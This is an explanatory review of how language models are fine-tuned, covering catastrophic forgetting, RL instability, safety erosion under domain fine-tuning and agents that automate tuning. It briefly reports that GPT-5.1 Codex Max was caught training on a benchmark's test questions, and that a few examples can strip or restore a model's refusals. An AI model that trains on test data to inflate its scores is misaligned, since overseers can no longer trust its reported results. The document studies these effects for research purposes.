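# Catastrophic forgetting, reinforcement learning stability and alignment trade-offs in automated domain fine-tuning

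## Background: how a language model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a narrower set of data or tasks. Hospitals, law firms and software companies use it to adapt a general model to their own work, at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. This often works, but fine-tuning can also erase abilities the model had before or weaken its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A run that uses reinforcement learning can also collapse partway and leave a model that repeats itself. Increasingly, an AI agent rather than an engineer chooses the data, the training method and when to stop, with the aim of raising one target score. A score on medical or legal questions is a poor measure of the model's other abilities, so a run can raise that score and still leave the model worse for most purposes.

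### The model as a policy

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of training methods, write the probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* as a product over its tokens:

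$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token and $y_T$ the last, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model's weights, the numbers that training changes, determine these probabilities. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 has probability $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.04$.

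The symbol π stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is therefore the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and fine-tuning changes that distribution. The probabilities for any single prompt must add up to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. This constraint doesn't apply across prompts, so a model could in principle change its answers on contract law without changing its poetry. In practice, both depend on the same weights, so training on one can change the other, which causes most of the problems with fine-tuning.

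Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a large and varied collection of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it a reliable assistant. Developers then train it to follow instructions, to give the kinds of answers people prefer and, often, to solve problems with checkable answers. They also give it safety training at this later point, so that it declines harmful requests and acts within set limits. A hospital that downloads a model normally gets one that has been through all these stages, then fine-tunes it further. The downloaded model is the starting model, the baseline for judging whether the hospital's fine-tuning has caused any loss.

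### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer collects prompts together with good responses, written by people or by another model, and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL) the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers. The model produces its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. The first is the SFT loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

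$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The prompts *x* come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the responses *y* from an outside source $\pi_\beta$, such as a group of physicians or a stronger model. The loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to those responses. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each token adds a separate term to the loss. In the three-token example the terms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so the least likely token accounts for over 70 percent of the total. The training signal in SFT is therefore strongest where the given response departs from what the model would have written.

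The RL objective, in its basic policy-gradient form, looks almost the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot A(x, y)\big]$$

Now the responses come from π, the model in training, and each one is weighted by its advantage, *A*. The advantage measures how much better a response scored than the model's other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model answers a question about a drug dose four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward minus that average, which gives 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Most of the RL experiments on forgetting and collapse use GRPO, which computes advantages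 from groups of responses in much this way.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of policy gradient in which the responces come from a fixed dataset and every advantage equals 1. SFT therefore treats every response as one to imitate, whereas RL uses the model's own responses and can also push it away from its mistakes. With SFT, a developer can teach a model something it would never have produced unaided, such as a hospital's private coding scheme. RL can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. If all four answers about the drug dose are wrong, all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

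On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained. All other data are off-policy, which for Zhao and colleagues includes human demonstrations, the output of other models, and stored responses from earlier versions of the same model. The distinction matters because a model trained on a physician's text learns to choose the next token after the physician's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own sentences, including any errors. On-policy training prepares it for this by training it on text it generated itself.

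A developer can use on-policy data without RL. Shenfeld and colleagues describe a procedure that samples responses from the model, discards the wrong ones and applies the SFT loss to the rest. The data are on-policy, but nothing pushes the model away from its errors. When SFT and RL damage a model to different degrees, procedures like this help researchers work out whether the on-policy data or the training against errors is responsible.

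### Measuring how far a model has moved

To say how much fine-tuning has changed a policy, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, because the first determines how much weight each outcome gets, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

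Take a prompt with two possible answers. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Measured from the new model to the old, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37$$

and from the old model to the new it is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 \approx 0.51$$

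Both values are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The gap between 0.37 and 0.51 widens quickly as the new model becomes more one-sided.

| New model's probabilities | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

In this example, KL(new‖old) cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while KL(old‖new) grows without limit as the new model's probability of giving the second answer approaches zero. KL(old‖new) is therefore more sensitive to behaviour that the starting model had and the new one has lost. KL(new‖old) becomes large when the new model regularly does what the starting model almost never did. RL methods commonly penalise KL(new‖old) to keep the policy near a reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues relate KL(old‖new), which they call the "forward" divergence, to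 forgetting.

A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers sample responses from the first distribution and average the log-ratio of each response's probabilities under the two distributions. The result depends on the prompts they choose, so a small divergence on medical prompts does not by itself show that the model is unchanged on legal ones.

### Catastrophic forgetting

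Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Researchers were studying it decades before today's language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, reports that accuracy on the old facts fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within one to five learning trials on the new ones. It fell to 1 percent after five more trials and to zero by 15 trials. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in a range of networks trained on items in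 sequence.

The speed at which neural networks forget surprised people. Psychologists had long known that new learning interferes with old, but when human subjects learned one set of word pairs and then a conflicting set, they forgot the first set gradually. French attributes the difference to the networks' single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from one case to another, but it also means that an update for 2 + 3 changes the weights that produced the answer to 1 + 3. He adds that a network that fails every old item can sometimes relearn them very quickly, so a failed test does not prove that the knowledge is gone, although later work found cases in which it was.

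These experiments illustrate a more general problem, the stability-plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explain that a learning system needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep what it has. With too much plasticity it constantly forgets, and with too much stability it can hardly learn. They also point out that networks of this kind learn many things well when training alternates among all of them in small steps. Pre-training does roughly that, since it mixes medicine, law, code and conversation throughout. Fine-tuning on medicine alone returns to the sequential training of the 1989 experiment. The losses in a large language model are usually partial, which makes them easier to miss.

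### A hospital's model

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge summaries and answer clinicians' questions might take an openly available model and fine-tune it on medical questions and answers. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) did nearly this with six models, using SFT on about 534,000 medical examples. The largest, Apertus-70B, improved from 48.35 to 54.56 percent on the average of five medical benchmarks, and a panel of three AI judges gave it a win rate of 89.7 percent against its starting model on clinicians' test cases. However, four of the six models, including Apertus-70B, lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about the form of its answer. The hospital could end up with a model that knows more medicine but is worse at keeping a summary to the required template. All six models gained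 on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the marking criteria, so an automated system that selected models on that score would have accepted all of them. Part of Apertus-70B's gain came from writing longer answers, which grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters on average. Correcting for length cut its improvement from 10.0 points to 4.6.

Suppose the hospital next uses RL to improve how a model reads chest X-rays. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) tried this with University Hospital Bonn in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, using 2,000 examples for SFT and 1,000 for RL. In their early RL runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, dropped sharply, the outputs became repetitive and the scores on held-out images fell fast. They stopped these collapses by limiting the size of each update and adding a penalty on KL(new‖old), among other changes. The completed RL training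 raised the score by 23 percent on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, whose labels follow the same scheme as the training data, but lowered it by 19 percent on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center. RL can also be unstable on tasks without images. In *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support* (2025), a full RL set-up ran stably for 3,500 steps, but it became unstable after about 600 steps without the component that smoothed the reward.

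The effect on safety behaviour is harder to predict. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned small models for healthcare, law and finance and tested each on 200 harmful requests. Among models with prior safety training, compliance rose by about 3 percentage points on average and by about 10 in the worst case, a healthcare model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety fell in the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but improved in a fourth, UltraMedical.

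Harmless general-purpose data may weaken a model's refusals more than medical data does. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on harmless everyday instructions or programming tasks, it complied with between 53 and 85 percent, depending on the dataset, the run and the grader. After a run on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it complied with 0.3 percent. If that pattern holds across models, a hospital that added ordinary instruction data to its medical set to restore the model's lost skill at following instructions could weaken the model's refusals more than the medical data did.

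## How an automated fine-tuning system works

Someone fine-tuning a model for medicine has to find and clean the medical data, decide whether to mix in general instruction data, choose between SFT and RL, set the learning rate, decide when to stop training and pick which version of the model to keep. An automated tuning system is an AI agent or search program that makes these decisions and judges the result, nearly always by one score. The agent is a language model inside a scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output so the model can choose the next command.

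### The loop, step by step

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) describes the loop in more detail than most papers. Its system runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepts a request as short as "fine-tune Llama 3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge". Llama 3.2-3B is a small open model, and ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions. The agent identifies the type of task from the request, which determines how to score it, and looks up published results to estimate a realistic score.

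Next, the agent finds data. If the request names a known benchmark, it downloads the real dataset. For a custom task with no public data, it has a stronger "teacher" model write examples. Before any training, it sets aside a validation set and keeps it out of the training data. About 65 percent of the training examples are ordinary questions with correct answers. The other 35 percent are hard negatives, which are inputs that look like one case but need the answer to another. For a hospital's medical coding model, a note about chest pain after a fall might be a hard negative for heart disease. The datasets are small, typically 100 to 200 examples for classification and 500 to 3,000 for tasks that need written answers.

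The agent has to choose the method, settings and data together. Training on answers with worked reasoning takes more passes over the data than training on bare answers, and a larger dataset may need a lower learning rate. Atreja and colleagues therefore treat a training plan as one object, *p* = (*D*, *H*, *S*), where *D* is the dataset, *H* the settings, and *S* the learning strategy, such as whether the training answers include reasoning. The agent tries to maximise *f*(*p*), the validation score of the resulting model. No formula gives *f*(*p*), so the agent has to train the model and test it. Training alone takes 10 to 30 minutes for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

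After each test the agent revises the plan by a fixed rule:

| Validation score | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Rebuild the dataset |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Keep the dataset and change the settings |
| Above 0.95 | Add two or three examples for each remaining kind of error |
| Lower than in the previous round | Return to the previous dataset and settings |

By default, the agent stops when it reaches a target of 0.96. It may lower that target if it decides that a small model can't fix the remaining errors.

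On ARC-Challenge, the search ran for 11 rounds. The starting model was a base model, meaning it had only been pre-trained, and it scored 5.3 percent, well below chance. One branch of the search taught it the answer format and raised the score to 61.3 percent, which accounts for 56 of the 67 points gained overall. Another branch added worked reasoning and reached 68.6 percent. In round 6, the agent combined reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1 with additional data and reached 72.6 percent. Every later round scored lower, and the agent discarded them all.

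Selecting the version with the highest validation score biases that score upward. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and the validation score of each carries a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will exceed the true value by about 1.9 points on average. A system that reports the score it used for selection will therefore tend to overstate its gain, and by more as the number of rounds grows. A second test set, used once at the end, removes the bias.

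Pioneer Agent has another mode for models already in use. It starts from logged failures, sorts them into types, and separates the ones that training can fix from those with other causes, such as a badly written prompt. The objective then includes a limit on damage:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} f(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(p) \le 2$$

Here *r*(*p*) counts the questions in a held-out sample that the current model answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. If the model has been fine-tuned before, the agent mixes some of the old training data back in. It also restarts each round from the original foundation model, so damage from one update can't accumulate in the next. Atreja and colleagues tested this mode on seven sets of synthetic logs with increasing amounts of noise. The agent raised or maintained the model's score on all seven, while retraining indiscriminately on all the logs lowered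 scores by up to 43 points. In a test on intent classification (working out what a user wants), accuracy rose from 84.9 to 99.3 percent.

The limit protects only the abilities that the sample covers. Because the sample comes from the model's own past traffic, it would not reveal the loss of an ability that users had not yet used. When the agent builds a model from scratch, it drops the limit because there is no deployed model to protect. However, some of those runs started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, which already had many abilities it could lose.

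### From a list of settings to an open search

Automated machine learning (AutoML), which predates AI agents, traditionally searches a list of settings that an engineer drew up in advance. For example, four learning rates, three training lengths and two sizes of LoRA matrix make 24 combinations, and at 30 minutes each a full search takes 12 hours. Better search methods try fewer combinations and use the results so far to predict how the rest would perform. None of these methods can take a step that isn't on the list, such as finding and removing drug-dose examples that confuse milligrams with micrograms.

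*AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list but lets language models choose from it. The choices are arranged in a handmade graph, which starts with whether to fine-tune the model or have it look up documents when it answers, then covers the training method and the range for each setting. At every branch, some agents propose an option using records of about 100,000 published models and datasets, and others check it against the user's budget and data. A final stage finds exact settings. It trains about three times on a tenth of the data, has a language model predict how the score would vary as each setting changes, and fits a statistical model to the real and predicted results to decide what to try next.

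A search confined to the graph may miss the best plan, and Sinha and colleagues give a bound on the cost:

$$L^*_{\text{graph}} \le L^*_{\text{all}} + K\varepsilon$$

The two starred terms are the lowest expected error among plans in the graph and the lowest among all plans. *K* limits how fast the error changes as the settings change, and ε is the distance between the best plan overall and the best plan in the graph. If the ideal learning rate lies just outside the permitted range, ε is small and the restriction adds little error. The bound doesn't guarantee this when a training method is missing from the graph, because the graph may contain no similar method.

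Across ten tasks, including medical exam questions and case law, AutoAdapt was on average 25 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than earlier AutoML agents, but took about 15 minutes and $4 more per task. Sinha and colleagues also compared the systems on eight tasks where all of them had to use the same model, method and number of passes over the data. There, AutoAdapt's average lead over each of the three rival agents was only 3 to 6 percent, and one of them did better at mathematics. Most of AutoAdapt's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing the model and method, and much less from fine adjustment of settings.

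TREX has no such list. Its designers, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, divide the work between two agents. The Researcher reads papers, looks for datasets and writes an experimental plan, usually with three to five variants to train in parallel. The Executor turns the plan into code and runs it on a cluster of GPUs, the processors used for training. Each round of experiments is a node in a tree, and each new round branches off an earlier one. To decide where to branch, the system computes a value for every node *v*:

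$$\text{UCT}(v) = \frac{Q_v}{N_v} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{P(v)}}{N_v}}$$

$Q_v$ is the total reward collected at the node, $N_v$ the number of visits to it, and $N_{P(v)}$ the number of visits to its parent. The first term is the node's average score, and the second is a bonus that is larger for nodes with fewer visits. For example, if the parent has five visits and *c* is 0.2, a recipe with four visits and an average score of 0.60 gets a value of 0.73, while one with a single visit and a score of 0.55 gets 0.80. The system expands the less explored recipe, even though its average score is lower.

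Ma and colleagues tested TREX on ten fine-tuning tasks, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B and at most 20 rounds per task. With Gemini 3 Pro as the Researcher, the model improved on all ten. On molecule design it rose from 0.182 to 0.681, above the 0.642 of a general model with 235 billion parameters. It went from 0.242 to 0.409 on Chinese legal tasks, but only from 0.532 to 0.581 on computer science questions. On clinical notes it rose from 0.205 to 0.502, while the large model scored 0.240. Scores on that task are based on words shared with reference notes, so the small model may have gained a good deal by learning their wording. These figures come from the best round of each search, so selection may have inflated them somewhat.

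Most of the agent's ideas did not help. After setting a baseline for each task, TREX attempted 200 revisions, of which 173 ran to completion and 38 improved the result. With a weaker open model as the Researcher, 147 ran to completion and only 17 improved the result.

### PostTrainBench

The results of Pioneer Agent, AutoAdapt and TREX are hard to compare because they use different tasks and baselines. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent the same job. The agent gets a base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 data-centre GPU, but no starter code, training data or recommended settings. Four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks make 28 pairings. The agent may test its work on the target benchmark during the run but may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.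 A second AI agent inspects the code afterwards, and any run it flags for cheating receives the base model's score.

The overall result is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where the two scores belong to the developers' own instruction-tuned models and to the untouched base models. A point on a benchmark where official tuning gained little counts for more than a point where it gained a lot. Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2 points.

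In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2 percent, against 51.1 percent for the official models. The scores below are averages over the four models:

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown examples | After tuning by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
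| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (easier subset) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of the threefold rise over the base score comes from learning to answer in the required format. The second column of scores involves no training. Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format, and the base models then did slightly better on four of the seven benchmarks than the models Opus 4.6 had trained. On GPQA, each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent, but a base model scores 8.5 because it often fails to give an answer in the required form. Opus 4.6 raised that to 25.5, about the level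 of chance, and this increase alone made up nearly a quarter of its total gain.

Function calling is the clear exception. In BFCL, the model receives a plain-language request and the specification of a software function, and has to write the exact call. Examples in the prompt barely help, whereas training raises the average from 1.5 to 75.9 percent. Agents also beat the developers' instruction-tuned releases on this benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent, compared with 67 for Google's version, and an agent tuned SmolLM3-3B to 91 percent, compared with 84 for its developer's release. The judge caught GPT-5.1 Codex Max training on BFCL's test questions in other runs, so the 89 percent is valid only if the judge was right to clear that run. Rank and colleagues count a third win on GPQA, where an agent tuned Gemma-3-4B to 33 percent, compared with 31 for Google's version.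 With 448 questions, each of those scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

The comparison with Google is also uneven. Google was tuning for conversation, reasoning, many languages and safety at once, with far more computing time, while the agent was tuning for one test. The experiment did not measure how well the model that scored 89 percent could do anything else.

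The scaffold, the software surrounding the model, makes a large difference to the scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 19.7 percent in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7 percent in an open-source one, about the same as no training. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns the habits of experienced engineers into written procedures for the agent. The agent must use one training library, check that its examples match the format of the test, make a small trial run before a large one, evaluate with the benchmark's own command and log every round. It still chooses the data and the plan. With these procedures, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.21 to 26.94 percent, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 12.13 to 19.58 percent.

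The gain for GPT-5.4 is not much larger than ordinary variation, since its overall score in the original tests had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. Yu and colleagues also removed the procedures one group at a time, on Qwen3-4B only, and every partial set scored below the plain agent. The full set scored 32.6 and the plain agent 26.7, but the score was 20.2 without the training procedures and about 24 when either the evaluation group or the planning and logging group was removed. An incomplete set of procedures may be worse than none, or single runs may be too noisy to rank.

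Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 17.1 percent. The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 reports a score of 27.9 percent for the best agent, while the official models are still at 51.1 percent.

### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, in which a model completes short Python functions. The agent listed seven tasks, confirmed that it had an H100 and tested the base model on 20 problems, none of which the model solved. The agent searched the web for a public set of programming exercises and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. The script removed any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, to keep test questions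 out of the training data.

The first training run was far too big. It was set to make two passes over about 203,000 examples, and after 5 hours and 43 minutes it was 38 percent complete, with an estimated nine hours to go. The command timed out, and with just under four hours left, the agent cut the run to one pass over 20,000 examples, which finished.

The trained model would not load at first, because Gemma 3 also handles images and the testing software needed a configuration file for them. The agent fetched the missing file from the original model, and the trained model then solved 28.7 percent of 150 problems. A last run with 30,000 examples and two passes raised the score to 37.3 percent. The agent copied that version into the submission folder after 9 hours and 20 minutes and 104 turns. The fees for the agent itself were $4.62.

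The agent did not estimate the length of the first run before starting it, as an experienced engineer probably would have, and this mistake used up more than half the available time. It handled the recovery and the precaution against contamination competently. But every test in the record is a HumanEval test, so the agent could not have known if the training had made the model worse at arithmetic or French.

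### What the agents chose

The agents in PostTrainBench could use any training method, and all of them relied mainly on SFT. The only RL method Rank and colleagues found was GRPO. Only Claude models used it, always after SFT and with a simple check for the correct answer as the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33 percent of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent. The results don't show that GRPO improved performance. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest HumanEval score of any agent, 42.4 percent, but on GSM8K and GPQA, where it also used GRPO, it scored well below Opus 4.6.

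The ten-hour limit must be part of the reason agents rely on SFT. RL has to generate many responses for every prompt, and a base model that can't yet format an answer will often fail on all of them. Examples of SFT code are also plentiful online. But a longer time limit might not change much by itself, since many agents stopped well before ten hours. Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs and gave them up for that reason.

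Agents differed more in how much of the model they changed. GPT-5.3 Codex used LoRA in almost every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro updated all the weights in about two thirds of its tasks. They spent the rest of their effort on data and settings. Opus 4.6 wrote at least three versions of its training script per task, and sometimes eight or more, but nearly all were variations on SFT.

Yu and colleagues tracked GPT-5.4 over the ten hours in their own system. In the first two hours, the agent mostly measured the base model and matched prompts and answer formats to the test. After that, it wrote more training examples of its own and tried other methods, including direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. That method improved the result in only 1 of 35 attempts, compared with 8 of 26 for choosing data that resembled the benchmark and 7 of 31 for changing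 the prompt template. In the last hours, the agent studied the remaining errors and ran the full benchmark more often.

GPT-5.4 continued training from the best model it had trained so far 322 times and went back to the base model only 133 times. Continuing takes less computing time, and with a few hours left it may be the only practical choice. But it matters for forgetting, because it turns a single fine-tuning run into a sequence of runs on slightly different data, much like the sequential training in the 1989 addition experiment. Pioneer Agent avoids this by restarting from the base model every round, which takes more computing time. PostTrainBench can't show which policy leaves the better model, because it scores only the target benchmark and starts from base models that have not yet had any instruction or safety training to forget.

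## Why training on one domain damages other abilities

When two tasks rely on the same weights, whether an update for one harms the other depends on both tasks' gradients. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each update moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far.

### One step on shared weights

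Write $L_{\text{old}}$ for the loss on an earlier ability, $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss on the new domain, and $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ for their gradients. A step of plain gradient descent on the new data changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in a loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights:

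$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}} \cdot (-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}) = -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Take a model with two weights, an old gradient of (1, −2), a new gradient of (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. The dot product is 1 − 2 = −1, so a training step on the new domain raises the old loss by about 0.1 while lowering the new loss by about 0.2. The step lowers both weights. Lowering the first reduces both losses by about 0.1, but lowering the second reduces the new loss by about 0.1 and raises the old loss by about 0.2. If the dot product had been positive, training on the new domain would have improved the old ability.

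Now suppose that half of each training batch comes from the old data. The step then follows the average of the two gradients, (1, −0.5), and both losses fall:

| Training data | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|
| New only | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Half old, half new | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Mixing slows improvement on the new task. In general, a small mixed step changes the sum of the two losses by $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,|g_{\text{old}} + g_{\text{new}}|^2$, which is never positive. One of the losses can still rise for a while, but its gradient usually grows as it rises, which turns later steps toward reducing it. Sequential training never computes the old task's gradient, so nothing corrects a rise in the old loss.

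*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) defines the ideal objective for SFT as the loss on the domain data plus the loss on the general data. It adds that developers can rarely optimise this sum directly, partly because they have limited access to the general data. For example, a hospital that downloads a model usually doesn't get the text it was trained on.

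A well-trained model sits near a minimum of its old loss, where the old gradient is close to zero and the formula predicts almost no harm. The next term in the approximation then matters:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

$H_{\text{old}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the current weights. At a minimum of the old loss, a step in any curved direction raises the loss, and sharper curvature raises it more. Once the weights have moved away from the minimum, the gradient of the old loss is no longer zero and the first term applies again.

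These approximations describe one small step, and fine-tuning may take thousands. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested when a first-order model remains accurate. They slightly disturbed the weights of language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters during LoRA fine-tuning, and predicted the effect on each model's preference for the right answer to each question. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. However, five predictions of forgetting over a run, all based on the first-order model, failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any for which they had validated the first-order model. The effects also stopped scaling in proportion after about ten steps with the Adam optimiser. Gradients explain how interference arises, but we can't predict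 which facts a model will lose by measuring them at the start of a run.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model that fails old questions may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have lost access to it, like the early networks that relearned quickly. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested which had happened in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. During those steps, the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions, so their dot product was negative.

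Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent for the model saved after 150 steps, and to 96 percent for the model from the end of training. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts. By the end of training, accuracy had dropped by about 80 points, and retraining recovered all but about 4 of them. Similarly, ten training examples removed refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and ten others restored them.

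A different prompt can sometimes restore lost capabilities, as Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 (cited in Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*). *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in models further trained on code. When asked a general question in the chat format, such a model might put the answer inside a block of code, so it appeared to have forgotten a lot. The measured forgetting was much smaller when the prompt included a few worked examples.

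Palit and colleagues traced how a model loses access to facts it has learned. They trained a model on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, with details such as home towns and employers taken from a separate list for each group. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details all came from B's list. The model's recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered even though none of those facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

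The collapse comes from interference between questions of the form "The hometown of X is", which have similar representations inside the model. Early updates push all of those representations in one shared direction, towards B's list. A's facts keep their positions relative to one another but score lower than B's answers. Later, the model has to tell the new people apart, and training reverses much of the shared push because it gets in the way. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause the slow final decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

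Forgetting doesn't always undo itself like this. In the pre-trained model OLMo 2 1B, old facts came back when the new facts were about invented people with random answers, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. A car's name is a clue that a carmaker built it, so the shared push stays useful and training never removes it. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, so they were still in the model. Medical data probably resembles the products more than the invented people, since symptoms are clues to diagnoses, so a hospital shouldn't rely on longer training to bring lost abilities back.

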